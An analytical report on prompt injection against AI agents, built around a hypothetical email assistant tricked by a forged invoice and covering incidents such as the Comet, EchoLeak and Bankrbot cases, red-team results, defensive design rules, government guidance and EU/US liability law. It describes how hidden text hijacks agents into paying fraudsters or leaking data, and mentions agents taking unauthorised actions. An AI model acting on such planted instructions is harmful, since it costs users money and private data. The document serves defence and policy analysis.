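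Users can also end up with a product whose developer has tried and failed to fix a known weakness. *Anthropic’s auto-clicking AI Chrome extension raises browser-hijacking concerns* describes how the security team at Brave, which makes a rival browser, used hidden text in a Reddit post to make Perplexity's Comet browser open a user's Gmail. Perplexity attempted a fix, but Brave later confirmed that the weakness remained.

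A short calculation shows how much switching it would take. Suppose a developer withdraws an agent that attackers can hijack 1.4% of the time. A fraction f of its users move to one with a rate of 7.6%, and the rest stop using agents. These are the two rates for Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's tests. If attackers send the same messages as before, the number of hijackings rises only if

f × 7.6% > 1.4%

Withdrawing the agent would therefore increase hijackings only if more than about 18% of its users switched to rivals. If its hijacking rate were close to zero, it would take only a few. If it were no better protected than its rivals, withdrawing it couldn't increase hijackings even if everyone switched. The argument therefore supports staying in the market only for the developers of the best-protected agents.

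There is little evidence about how many people would switch. Demirer and colleagues compared adopters with similar developers from a year earlier because so many developers who appeared not to use AI tools were using them privately. But nobody had withheld the tools from those developers. The number who would switch probably also depends on who withholds agents. If one company does, its customers can go to a competitor. A law covering every company would leave them fewer alternatives, although they could still build agents on models that anyone can download.

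### Do defences improve only through use?

Developers also say they learn from releasing their products. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI calls this iterative deployment, which means starting conservatively and improving from real-world use. That passage is about safeguards against people who misuse the model for hacking, but Parker makes a similar point about injection, writing that Google can't easily get the balance right at first without seeing how people's tasks interact with its guardrails. One guardrail restricts which websites the agent can read from or act on, and Google launched a simpler version of it and planned to adjust it later. If the restriction is too strict, it blocks legitimate work, and Google can't list in advance everything people will ask for.

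Outsiders can also find attacks that earlier tests missed. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test Auto Mode in its coding agent, and none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models, according to *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026). Willison also reports that by late August 2026, Johann Rehberger had found an attack on the same feature that Rehberger said worked 80% of the time. Anthropic had recently turned the feature on by default.

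But developers can learn a great deal and improve defences without a public release. OpenAI's GPT-Red found successful attacks in 84% of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*. In one test it got an AI-powered vending machine in OpenAI's office to change prices and cancel other customers' orders. OpenAI reports that, after training against GPT-Red, GPT-5.6 Sol failed six times less often on the company's hardest test of direct injections. Google builds malicious websites, isolated from the real web, to attack Chrome's agent.

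A weaker and more plausible claim is that releasing an agent lets developers learn what people ask for and lets researchers like Rehberger examine it. A developer can get much of this from a limited release. Anthropic first released its Chrome agent as a research preview, partly to find problems, and improved the safeguards before giving more people access. Developers can also pay outsiders to look for weaknesses, as Google does with rewards of up to $20,000 for serious security breaches of its agent in Chrome. They could offer the same rewards for attacks on an agent that only volunteers can use.

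Developers also can't learn from real attacks that nobody notices, and attackers can study a released product for as long as they like. A small trial limits the damage while developers learn, but if Maria volunteered for one, her clients still wouldn't have agreed to the risk.

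## What restrictions lie between a ban and free deployment?

A small trial limits how many people use an agent, but not what the agent can do for each of them. Developers and organisations can instead restrict the tasks it does, the powers it holds at one time, the actions it takes without approval, or the places where people may use it. An agent that meets one of these restrictions may not meet another.

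Suppose Maria gives her email assistant a tool that pays bills from her practice's bank account. The assistant reads incoming invoices, matches them to work she has ordered and pays them. A stranger posing as her surveyor emails an invoice for $4,800 with a new account number. The stranger also includes a hidden paragraph telling the assistant that Maria has already approved the change.

### Limiting the tasks

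In joint guidance of 1 May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Until security practices and standards mature, they want organisations to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. They also suggest considering whether to simplify or drop a tedious process before giving it to an agent.

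Paying invoices fairly clearly fails this test, since a bank account is sensitive and a completed transfer can be hard to reverse. Summarising the inbox is a less clear case, because the task seems harmless but Maria's inbox contains her clients' plans. An assistant that reads all of it handles sensitive data even if it does nothing else. On a strict reading, the advice would limit her to something like an assistant that sorts a separate mailbox for trade newsletters. The agencies set no threshold in money or number of records, so each organisation has to decide what counts as low risk.

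In the agencies' procurement scenario, an organisation lets an agent approve purchases and write to suppliers. To save trouble, the organisation gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contract files, and reviews those permissions only at launch. Other agents gradually come to rely on its output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool connected to the agent and uses the agent's access to alter contracts and approve payments. These actions trigger no alarm because a trusted agent with valid permissions carried out every step.

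The attacker in this scenario gets in through a compromised tool, but a prompt injection in an email could do the same damage, because the damage depends on what the agent can reach. Many of the remedies that the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend concern access. They include credentials that expire when the job is done, a fresh permission check at every request, and a rule that agents can't change their own privileges. Maria's assistant might get a credential that lets it pay one invoice she has named and then expires. The forged invoice would still arrive, but the assistant would have no standing permission to pay it.

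The guidance also covers high-stakes actions, for which the agencies recommend approval by a person and agreement among several agents. They acknowledge that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence. They therefore seem to expect many organisations to go beyond low-risk tasks, even though they seem to regard such tasks as the right limit. The guidance is advice and cannot stop these organisations. The agencies describe it as general in nature and accept no responsibility for losses from relying on it.

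The UK agency added two posts of its own. NCSC's *Thinking carefully before adopting agentic AI* (2026), which New Business reprinted, summarises the joint guidance published two weeks earlier. It adds a blunter test, that an agent is not ready for deployment if the organisation can't understand, monitor or contain its actions. The NCSC also wants organisations to settle in advance who owns the agent, who approves its access, who watches it and who can stop it, and to give those people a reason to step in. Maria's practice is so small that she has all four roles. She can cut off the assistant's access in a minute, but she can't watch it while she is on a building site.

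The second post, from 20 August, is interim advice until the NCSC finishes formal guidance. The NCSC wrote it after several incidents in which AI models took unauthorised actions, so injection was not the immediate reason. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the agency told organisations to decide first how much autonomy an agent needs, and not to rely only on the model's built-in safeguards. For riskier uses, it recommended a sandbox, network connections that are closed by default, and a separate identity for each agent. Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* adds that organisations should always be able to "pull the plug".

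The NCSC also told organisations to count logged-in sessions among the things a compromised agent could misuse. If Maria's assistant can operate a browser in which she is logged in to her bank, it may be able to make payments even without a payment tool.

*NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026) describes three levels of autonomy in the August post. An agent can suggest an action for a person to take, act with a person approving each step, or act alone. Heaton says the NCSC calls these levels human in, on and out of the loop, respectively. At the first level, Maria's assistant would list the bills due and she would pay them in her banking app. At the second, it would prepare each payment and wait for her to approve it. In the joint guidance, however, "human in the loop" also covers a person who approves an agent's actions, so anyone buying a product described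 in these terms should ask what the person does.

Limiting agents to low-risk tasks works only if someone can tell which tasks are low-risk, and that is hard. In September 2026 the NCSC published a framework for estimating the risk of automated actions that an organisation takes to defend its own network. The safest actions are often those that advise a person and leave the system alone, according to ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, said that researchers still have to find ways to prove that supposedly low-risk actions are low-risk. One of his open questions is whether AI could examine a system and identify every network call that system could make.

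### Limiting the combination of powers

Willison's "lethal trifecta" test rules out any agent that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. Maria's original assistant would fail this test however routine its tasks were.

Willison wrote the rule mainly for people who connect tools to models themselves. In 2025 many had begun to do this through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such connections. A company can usually fix a leak in its own product by blocking the route the data took, but it can't anticipate which tools a customer will combine. Even one tool can supply the whole trifecta. Willison's example is a GitHub connector that could read public bug reports written by anyone, read private code, and publish that code in proposed changes. He dismisses filters that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because he considers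 that a failing grade in web security. He advises users to avoid the combination entirely.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the same idea into a design rule with broader categories. Until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse injections, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- **A.** It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B.** It can access sensitive systems or private data.
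- **C.** It can change something or communicate with the outside.

A session is a stretch of work that starts with an empty context, so no earlier text can influence it. An agent that needs all three properties in one session shouldn't act on its own. At a minimum, it needs a person's approval or some other reliable check.

Maria's bill-paying assistant has all three properties. To let it run unsupervised under the rule, she has to remove one, and an attacker can still try some attacks whichever one she removes.

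| Property given up | What the assistant becomes | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A, untrustworthy inputs | It reads mail only from senders Maria has approved | An attacker writes from an approved sender's hacked account |
| B, sensitive systems and data | It can't reach her mailbox history or her bank account | It can no longer pay bills, but it could send unwanted messages |
| C, changes and communication | It prepares payments and Maria makes them | It gives her the attacker's account number |

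Meta analyzes a similar email agent and allows a milder version of the last choice, in which the agent may write to trusted recipients without asking. For payments, the equivalent is a list of bank accounts that Maria has already saved. The assistant then can't send $4,800 to a stranger's account, though an injection might still get it to pay the real surveyor twice.

Meta's other examples show how the rule limits agents in practice. A travel assistant that searches the web and knows the user's private details must ask before booking anything or paying a deposit. It also can't visit web addresses it composed itself, since an address can carry stolen data, as it did in EchoLeak. A research assistant may browse and fill in forms freely, but only in a sandboxed browser where the user isn't logged in to anything. A coding agent with access to live systems may read only material that its operators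 can trace to trusted authors.

An agent can also move from one pair of properties to another. In Meta's example, it first uses the internet without access to private systems, then loses the ability to communicate before it gains that access. Maria's assistant could look up a supplier online, lose its network access, and only then read her accounts. An injection from the supplier's website would still be in the assistant's context, so the assistant's report on the accounts might be false, but it couldn't send the accounts anywhere.

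#### When two properties are enough

The trifecta is about data theft, so using it as a general safety test will miss other harms. Suppose Maria gives the assistant a separate mailbox that contains only invoices. The assistant now reads no private data worth stealing, but the forged invoice can still cost her $4,800, because the attacker needs only untrusted content and a tool that can make payments. The Bankrbot theft was similar, since the attacker wanted the money in Grok's wallet rather than private data.

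Meta's rule handles this case better because a bank account is a sensitive system, which gives the assistant all three properties again. Other attacks are still possible when an agent has only two. The sandboxed research assistant can send large numbers of requests to any website, so an attacker who hijacked it could flood other people's sites with junk forms, harming strangers rather than the user. An assistant that only prepares payments can show Maria a false account number. Meta classes misinformation in an agent's answer as a lower-consequence outcome, but if Maria trusts the number, she loses the same $4,800.

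The joint guidance describes a case in which nothing leaves the company. An agent that installs security updates has permission to write anywhere on the company's devices. A malicious employee asks it to install an update and clear the firewall logs. The agent does both, although the employee has no authority to delete logs, and the record that investigators would need is lost. Whether the Rule of Two covers this case depends on whether the designer counted a colleague's request as an untrustworthy input.

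Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes a diagram for the rule that marks every pair of properties "Safe". But Meta itself writes that the rule reduces the severity of the risks, that designs which satisfy it can still fail, and that developers should use it alongside least privilege, not as a substitute. The diagram is easier to remember than these caveats, so a developer could well limit an agent to two properties and add no other protections.

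Counting the properties can also be difficult. EchoLeak worked even though Copilot couldn't send email, because the chat window loaded images from outside. A payment tool may also be a way to send messages. Many bank transfers include a short description, and the researchers who tested Bunq's assistant used that field to deliver an injection. A hijacked agent could use the same field to send data out, a few words at a time.

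David C's approach avoids the counting. He asks what an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. If the agent can make payments, the attacker could obviously steal money.

### Dropping to the sender's privileges

The NCSC's December 2025 post also includes a rule from a discussion on X between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. David C calls the rule "attractively simple". Nobody would give a random outsider access to privileged tools, so an agent reading that outsider's email shouldn't have access either.

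Under this rule, once the assistant opens the forged invoice, it can do only what the stranger could do. The stranger can ask Maria for money but can't take it from her account, so the assistant can only pass on the request. The rule applies whether or not the agent has seen anything private, so it prevents the theft that the trifecta doesn't cover.

The rule also blocks a lot of legitimate work. The real surveyor can't pay himself from Maria's account, so his genuine invoices would also have to wait for her. He can't search her mailbox, so the assistant couldn't look up the original order after opening his email. When Maria asks for a summary of messages from five people, the assistant should keep only the privileges that all five share, which may be almost none. A developer could make the assistant somewhat more useful by starting a fresh session for each message, or by tracking the source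 of each piece of data, as CaMeL does.

The rule then depends heavily on identifying who really wrote the text. If Maria's accountant may authorise payments, an attacker who forges an email from the accountant can authorise them too. A genuine email can also quote a stranger's text further down the thread. If the rule relied on account names, it would have allowed the Bankrbot theft, because the software could not detect that a stranger had dictated Grok's post.

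A valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions anyone has authorised there. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies, therefore tells security teams to check who an agent is acting for and to keep its tasks within permitted limits. In Maria's case, the bank can see that her assistant has a valid login, but not that it is following a stranger's email.

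### Asking a person to approve

Human approval is the usual fallback when an agent needs more power than these rules allow. Meta requires it, or an equally reliable check, for agents with all three properties. The joint guidance recommends it wherever a mistake would do serious harm, such as in system resets, outgoing network traffic and the deletion of critical records. The agencies also want a person to review requests to delete logs before they are carried out, which would have stopped the employee in the firewall case.

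The agencies insist that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions need approval. If the assistant decided, the hidden paragraph could cause it to treat a payment to the surveyor as routine. The approval request should also come from ordinary software that displays the account number in the actual payment order. If the model wrote the description of the payment, the attacker could influence what Maria reads before she clicks.

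How well approval works depends on how often people check and how good the check is. Let c be the share of requests that Maria checks, and d the chance that a check exposes a forged payment. The share of forged payments that get through is then

1 − c × d

If she checks half of the requests and a check has an 80% chance of exposing a forgery, approval stops 40% of forgeries. If the software asks her only about accounts she hasn't paid before, she will see far fewer requests and might check 95% of them. Approval would then stop 76% of forgeries, provided the attacker always needs a new account. But if she checks by rereading the email that deceived the assistant, her chance of exposing a forgery might be only 10%. She would then stop fewer than one forgery in ten, even if she checked 95% of the requests.

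A developer can learn little about either number from the approval rate in a product's records. Suppose 1 in 1,000 payment requests is forged. A user who catches every forgery will approve 99.9%, and a user who never looks will approve 100%. To learn how carefully people check, a developer could send volunteers harmless fake requests and count how many they approve.

Evidence from code review suggests that people check a smaller share of the work as its volume grows. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, this happened when AI tools increased the number of proposed code changes. Reviewing code takes longer than approving a payment, so the size of the drop doesn't carry over to Maria, but she would face the same pressure if she had to approve dozens of actions a day. The NCSC adds in its May post that agents can act faster than people can meaningfully review. Meta lists a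 user "blindly confirming" a warning as one way a design can fail even when it satisfies the Rule of Two.

Some agents also have no natural moment to ask for approval. Meta gives the example of a background process, where asking would be disruptive or ineffective. OpenAI's always-on dots fit that description fairly well. If Maria's assistant pays bills overnight, she either wakes up to a queue of requests or lets the payments go through without her approval while she sleeps.

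Developers have responded by having software do some of the checking. Willison notes in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* that Anthropic has made Auto Mode the default in Claude Code on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Auto Mode lets the software approve many actions that the user would otherwise have to. Meta is researching agents that would oversee other agents, and the joint guidance suggests that several agents agree before an action with moderate stakes is taken. Automated checks avoid the lapses that boredom causes in human reviewers, but for payments a fixed limit on the amount is still safer than review by a second model.

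Maria could also rely less on approval by making payments easier to undo. If the bank held every payment to a new account for two days, she could cancel the forged one after the real surveyor rang to ask about his money. The agencies' emphasis on reversibility supports this approach. A delay does little harm when a bill isn't due for a month, but cancelling a payment does nothing about a document that has already leaked.

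### Modes that switch functions off

Maria can also leave the restrictions to the company that makes the product. OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT in February 2026, first on its plans for large organisations, schools and health care, and extended it to personal accounts in June. When a user turns it on, ChatGPT limits or switches off many features that connect it to the web or other services. These include live web access, images in answers, file downloads, connections to other apps, and Agent Mode, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks on its own.

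The list covers the routes that EchoLeak and ShadowLeak used to send data out. In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT browses only stored copies of pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. Ordinary software enforces these limits, so they hold even if an injection has completely deceived the model. Stored pages can contain injections as easily as live ones, so ChatGPT could still give a false answer.

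On a personal account, Lockdown Mode would take away most of what Maria wants from a bill-paying assistant. She could paste an invoice into ChatGPT and ask whether it looked right, but she would make the payment herself. In organisations on the larger plans, an administrator can choose which apps, and which actions within each app, stay available. The administrator could let the assistant read invoices but not pay them, which is close to Meta's option of giving up property C.

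OpenAI says most users don't need Lockdown Mode, which it intended for a small group who face advanced attacks, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations. But criminals can also send forged invoices to people who aren't prominent, and Maria has clients' plans and a bank account to protect. An optional mode also helps most the people who already know about the danger.

For everyone else, OpenAI relies partly on warnings. It puts an "Elevated Risk" label on certain features of ChatGPT, Atlas and its coding agent Codex. A developer who gives Codex internet access sees the label and an explanation of the risk, and can limit the agent to a list of approved sites. The label doesn't change how the feature works, so it protects only people who act differently after reading it. OpenAI plans to remove each label once it decides that better safeguards have made the feature safe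 enough for general use, but its announcement gives no measurable standard for that decision.

### Bans on a particular agent

An organisation can also forbid its staff to use a particular product, as Gartner advised companies to do with AI browsers in December 2025. In March 2026, Chinese authorities imposed the most prominent government restrictions on OpenClaw, the open-source agent that an intruder had installed through Cline the month before. Users direct OpenClaw through messaging apps such as WhatsApp, and it can clear an inbox, book a restaurant and check them in for a flight. It had become very popular in China.

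The restrictions varied by institution. The Straits Times' *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* reports, citing unnamed people, that notices went to government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks. Some notices banned certain employees from installing OpenClaw on office computers and on personal phones that used the company's network. One person said the ban extended to the families of military personnel. Other notices only required approval before use, and several organisations told staff who had already installed OpenClaw to report it for a security check. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* therefore overstates the restrictions.

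The notices gave "security reasons", and the reporting doesn't show that they named prompt injection. The Straits Times reports that cybersecurity experts objected to OpenClaw's mix of private data, untrusted content and outside communication, which one researcher called a "lethal trifecta". That was the experts' explanation, not the government's. The newspaper gives other possible motives, including Beijing's long-standing concern about controlling data and powerful new technology. It also mentions an agent that sent hundreds of unwanted messages after getting access to iMessage. The user said that the agent "went rogue", and the newspaper reports no attacker.

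The same week, a vulnerability database run by China's industry ministry published safety rules for people still allowed to use OpenClaw. According to Tom's Hardware, users should run the latest official version, give the agent minimal permissions, and keep it off the open internet as far as possible. The rules forbid administrator accounts, unofficial copies, add-ons that ask for passwords, and switching off the logs. The database also warned that connecting a messaging app can give the agent excessive power to read, change and delete files. Most of these rules would reduce the damage from an injection, though many seem aimed at malicious add-ons and careless installation.

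If Maria worked at one of the state banks with a full ban, she couldn't use OpenClaw to pay invoices, so there would be no agent for the forged email to deceive. That protects her better than any approval screen. But a ban on one product doesn't cover other agents with the same access. Tencent, Alibaba and several smaller companies had already launched their own versions of OpenClaw or tools that work with it, and it is unclear from the reports whether the notices covered those.

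While China's central government was restricting OpenClaw in government offices and large state banks, a district of Shenzhen proposed subsidies of up to 2 million yuan (about $289,000) for companies developing applications for it. The government evidently judged the risk by who was using the agent, since start-ups could experiment with software that bank employees could not install.

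## What does the law require, and who pays when an agent is hijacked?

No EU regulation or US federal statute expressly forbids companies from selling or using an agent because an injection could hijack it. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for hardware and software, comes closest. From 11 December 2027, it bars manufacturers from selling such products in the EU if they have "known exploitable vulnerabilities". Developers have known about prompt injection since 2022 and can't fully prevent it, so the rule, read literally, could keep most agents off the EU market.

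The main EU duties that bear on injection start on different dates.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Manufacturers must report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting (Cyber Resilience Act) |
| 9 December 2026 | New product liability rules, for products placed on the market from this date |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act duties for high-risk uses, such as recruitment |
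| 11 December 2027 | The rest of the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act duties for high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws cover |

### Is injection a known exploitable vulnerability?

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act (*Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024) defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. A vulnerability is exploitable if an adversary could use it effectively "under practical operational conditions". The flaws behind EchoLeak fit both definitions because Aim Security had a working attack on a particular product, which Microsoft could repair.

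Language models' general tendency to follow planted text is a harder case. The word "susceptibility" seems to cover it, but a manufacturer could reply that a tendency found in every model isn't a flaw in its own product, or that an attack that works twice in a thousand attempts isn't effective. The second reply is weak if the attacker can email 10,000 agents at once, since about 20 of those attacks would succeed at that rate.

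No court has applied the rule yet, because it doesn't take effect until December 2027. cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026) notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. As of July 2026, there was no official technical standard that manufacturers could follow to be presumed compliant.

The literal reading also omits the qualification that manufacturers must meet the requirement "on the basis of the cybersecurity risk assessment" and "where applicable". The European Commission's draft *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (March 2026) calls the requirement a "risk-based obligation", which leaves the manufacturer to weigh how severe a vulnerability is, how easily attackers could use it and what damage they could do.

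The Commission published the final guidance in July. According to Freshfields' *Product Risks Today* (2026), a manufacturer that discovers a vulnerability just before a launch may weigh a short delay against releasing on schedule. It can't justify leaving the vulnerability unfixed by pointing only to cost, commercial strategy or its own appetite for risk. This advice is mostly about when to fix a vulnerability, but prompt injection has no complete fix, so a manufacturer would have to show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

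If it can't show that, the guidance suggests restricting the product. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) reports that the manufacturer may have to change the product's design, functionality or intended purpose when available measures can't adequately address a risk. For Maria's bill-paying assistant, that might mean removing the payment tool or allowing payments only to accounts she has saved.

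A warning probably wouldn't be enough. In the draft, the Commission wrote that manufacturers can't use information for users to make up for shortcomings in a product's design. On that view, a label like OpenAI's "Elevated Risk" could accompany other protections but not replace them.

The guidance isn't binding, though Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) expects the authorities that enforce the Act to look to it. Under the Act, a manufacturer with reason to believe its product doesn't comply must immediately correct, withdraw or recall it. If regulators decided that susceptibility to injection itself made a product non-compliant, many agents would be impossible to correct, and the rule would effectively ban them.

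### Which agents the Act covers

According to Orrick, the Act covers software that people download or install, but usually not software they only use over the internet. Users install OpenAI's Atlas browser, so it is probably a product under the Act. The parts that run on OpenAI's servers would then count too, because OpenAI designed them and the browser's agent wouldn't work without them. If Maria instead used an assistant through an ordinary web page, the Act probably wouldn't cover it, even though the same invoice could hijack it.

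Many companies build agents on models they rent from someone else. In its draft, the European Commission counts remote software as part of a product only if the manufacturer designed it or had it made to order, which excludes a rented model. The company selling the agent would still have to protect its product against whatever the model might do.

The manufacturer's duties mostly don't apply to free open-source software unless someone makes money from it. That could exempt OpenClaw, the agent that Chinese authorities restricted, but a company that sold a paid version would have to comply. Agents already on the market by 11 December 2027 are exempt from the main duties until their developer substantially modifies them. An update that let an email assistant make payments might well count, because it changes the risk so much.

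### Reporting a hijacking

The reporting duty has applied since September 2026 and also covers products sold before then. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and more detail within 72. It must send a final report within 14 days of having a corrective or mitigating measure, so even a partial defence starts that deadline. It must also tell the affected users.

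A vulnerability is "actively exploited" when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission. A researcher's demonstration doesn't count. The duty applies even if prompt injection was already widely known. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, it covers a manufacturer that knew of a vulnerability before September 2026 and learned only later that someone was exploiting it.

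NeuralTrust, which sells AI security and monitoring tools, treats a prompt injection used against an agent as an incident the agent's maker would have to report. That is a reasonable reading of the definitions, but it comes from a vendor, not a regulator.

If it is right, authorities will start to receive the information that the public record lacks, but only about attacks that manufacturers notice. A company that barely monitors its agents may never have anything to report. The 24 hours begin once an initial assessment gives the manufacturer a reasonable degree of certainty, and cyberresilienceact.eu notes that the reporting website doesn't record when that happened.

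### High-risk uses under the AI Act

The cybersecurity duty in Article 15 of the AI Act comes closer to describing prompt injection. NCSC-IE's *AI Cyber Security Risk Assessment* (2026) summarises it as requiring high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. A hidden instruction in a résumé is such an attempt against recruitment software.

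But the duty requires only an "appropriate" level of security, so a developer doesn't have to stop every attack. It also applies only to high-risk systems, which include AI used to screen job applicants or assess people's credit but not an assistant that pays an architect's bills. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the duty to the dates in the table. A product that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements can count as meeting this duty too, so how regulators settle the question about known vulnerabilities matters a great deal here.

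NCSC-IE, Ireland's national cyber security centre, adds that another EU law, the NIS2 Directive, requires organisations in critical sectors such as health care and energy to assess the risks of the AI they use, take security measures and report incidents.

### The new product liability rules

The laws above set out what companies must do before anything goes wrong. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive sets out when a manufacturer must compensate someone harmed by a defective product, even if the manufacturer wasn't careless. It treats software as a product, including software used online, so it covers agents that the Cyber Resilience Act does not.

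A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Freshfields explains that under the old rules, courts judged a product as it was on the day it went on sale. Under the new rules, a manufacturer that still controls a product through updates can also be liable for a defect that an update introduced or that a security update could have prevented. An agent's developer that knew how to block an attack but waited six months to do it would find it hard to defend a claim.

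If a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage, the manufacturer is still liable in full. The drafters gave the example of a third party exploiting a cybersecurity vulnerability. The manufacturer also can't exclude this liability by contract.

But the victim still has to show that the agent was defective, and it isn't clear whether an agent counts as defective if 0.2% of attacks succeed and no competitor does better. The directive also covers only certain kinds of damage, mainly injury, damage to property, and the loss of data that someone doesn't use for work. Maria might have a claim if a hijacked agent deleted her family photographs, but not if it sent $4,800 to a fraudster, because the directive doesn't cover purely financial losses. Those fall under each country's contract and negligence law. The Commission proposed a separate directive to make negligence claims about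 AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

### The United States

Federal work on agent security has so far produced research and voluntary standards, which place no legal obligations on developers. In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, part of the standards agency NIST, reported that newly written attacks raised the hijacking rate in one AgentDojo test from 11% to 81%. In January 2026, the institute, by then renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, asked the public how to secure AI agents and listed indirect prompt injection among the risks.

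The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair business practices under a much older law, and has used that power against companies with poor data security. A practice is unfair if it causes consumers substantial injury that they can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. This test is close to the comparison of benefit and expected loss that supporters of deployment propose. A developer would pass it more easily with an agent that asks users before paying than with one that relies on them to spot hidden text.

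State laws on the most advanced models, such as California's SB 53, deal with catastrophes that kill or injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. A California law in force since January 2026 is more useful to an ordinary victim. It bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still argue that they weren't careless or that someone else was at fault.

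The best-known court cases about AI systems acting for companies don't involve prompt injection. A federal judge in California allowed a job applicant to sue the software company Workday over allegedly discriminatory screening, and Amazon has sued Perplexity over an agent that shopped on its site. Air Canada suggested to a Canadian tribunal that its chatbot was responsible for its own wrong advice about a refund. The tribunal rejected this argument in 2024 and made the airline pay.

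### Who pays for the forged invoice?

Suppose Maria's assistant follows the instructions hidden in the forged invoice and sends $4,800 to the new account. By the time the real surveyor calls about his payment, the fraudster has emptied the account. The fraudster owes Maria the money, but nobody can find him. She still owes the surveyor $4,800 because he did the work and hasn't been paid.

**Maria and her practice.** The practice initially bears the loss because it authorized the assistant to pay. This would normally be true even if an employee had set the task, since employers usually absorb losses from honest mistakes. The assistant can't owe anything because it isn't a legal person.

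Maria would probably lose a claim against the bank, which received the order through a valid login. Under the rules that US states apply to business transfers, a payment generally binds the customer if the bank acted in good faith and followed a reasonable security procedure that the customer had agreed to.

She might do better in the UK, where banks have had to reimburse many victims of payment fraud, including very small businesses, for up to £85,000 since October 2024. But those rules describe a fraudster who deceives the customer, and a bank could argue that they don't apply because this one deceived her software. In the euro area, banks must also check whether the name on a payment matches the account, but the warning helps only if it reaches Maria and not just the assistant.

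The bank's position changes if it supplied the agent itself, as Bunq did. In *Deliverance AI says banks stay accountable when their AI agents fail* (Constantin, 2026), Mick McNeil, whose company sells banks software for controlling agents, says that people approve anything significant in his customers' systems. Constantin also reports that the UK's financial regulator has warned that companies building AI agents may need its authorisation, which could bring more developers under financial rules.

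**The agent's developer.** Maria's claim against the developer depends mostly on the contract. Software companies commonly supply their products "as is" and limit their liability to what the customer paid in the past year. OpenAI's consumer terms have used this formula, with the cap set at no less than $100. Maria pays $500 a year for her assistant, so under such a cap she could recover at most $500 of the $4,800, and only if she proved that the developer had broken the contract. She could try to sue for negligence, but US courts often refuse to award damages outside the contract when a faulty product causes only financial loss.

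Maria has no contract with the developer of the model her assistant runs on. The assistant's developer does have one, usually with a similar cap on liability. The model's published test results could also count against whoever relied on it. If a system card reports that some injections succeed, a company that builds a payment agent on that model can hardly claim that it didn't expect one to succeed.

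Under these terms, Maria would probably bear most of the loss, although she can do the least to make the model more resistant. But she controls what the assistant may pay and to whom, which is some reason to leave part of the loss with her.

### What an insurer might cover

Businesses can buy crime insurance against theft by computer, but insurers have long disputed whether it covers a payment a deceived employee chose to make. Two US appeals courts reached different results on fraudulent changes to a supplier's bank details. In 2016, one found that Apache, an oil company, wasn't covered because the fraudulent email was only incidental to a payment its staff had authorised. In 2018, the other found that American Tooling Center was covered for about $834,000 it had sent to an impostor. The policies and the applicable state laws differed.

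Maria's claim could be stronger because the assistant acted on the email without an employee deciding to pay. But her insurer could argue that she had authorised the assistant to use the account, and many policies exclude losses caused by authorised users. Some also cover this kind of fraud only if someone phoned the supplier to confirm the new details, which an assistant working overnight wouldn't have done.

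Insurers have also begun to exclude AI by name. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, has offered optional general liability exclusions for harm from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for other policies, including those that cover professional mistakes. These exclusions might not affect the $4,800, which a general liability policy wouldn't cover anyway. They matter more if the assistant leaks a client's plans and the client sues for $300,000, because Maria would expect her professional policy to pay for that.

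### Could liability replace a ban?

Lawmakers could allow risky agents and make someone pay for the harm they cause, instead of banning them. If Maria had to compensate her clients for their losses from a hijacking, she would count those losses along with her own, and would give up the assistant or restrict it if the total exceeded what it earned her. The government wouldn't have to decide which agents were too dangerous, and people whose agents did more good than harm could keep them.

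This works only if the person responsible can pay and the victim can trace the loss. If a hijacking happens with probability p in a year, the average amount Maria should expect to pay is

p × q × min(L, A)

Here L is the loss to others, A is the most she can pay, and q is the chance that the victim can trace the loss to her and prove it. The average harm to others is p × L.

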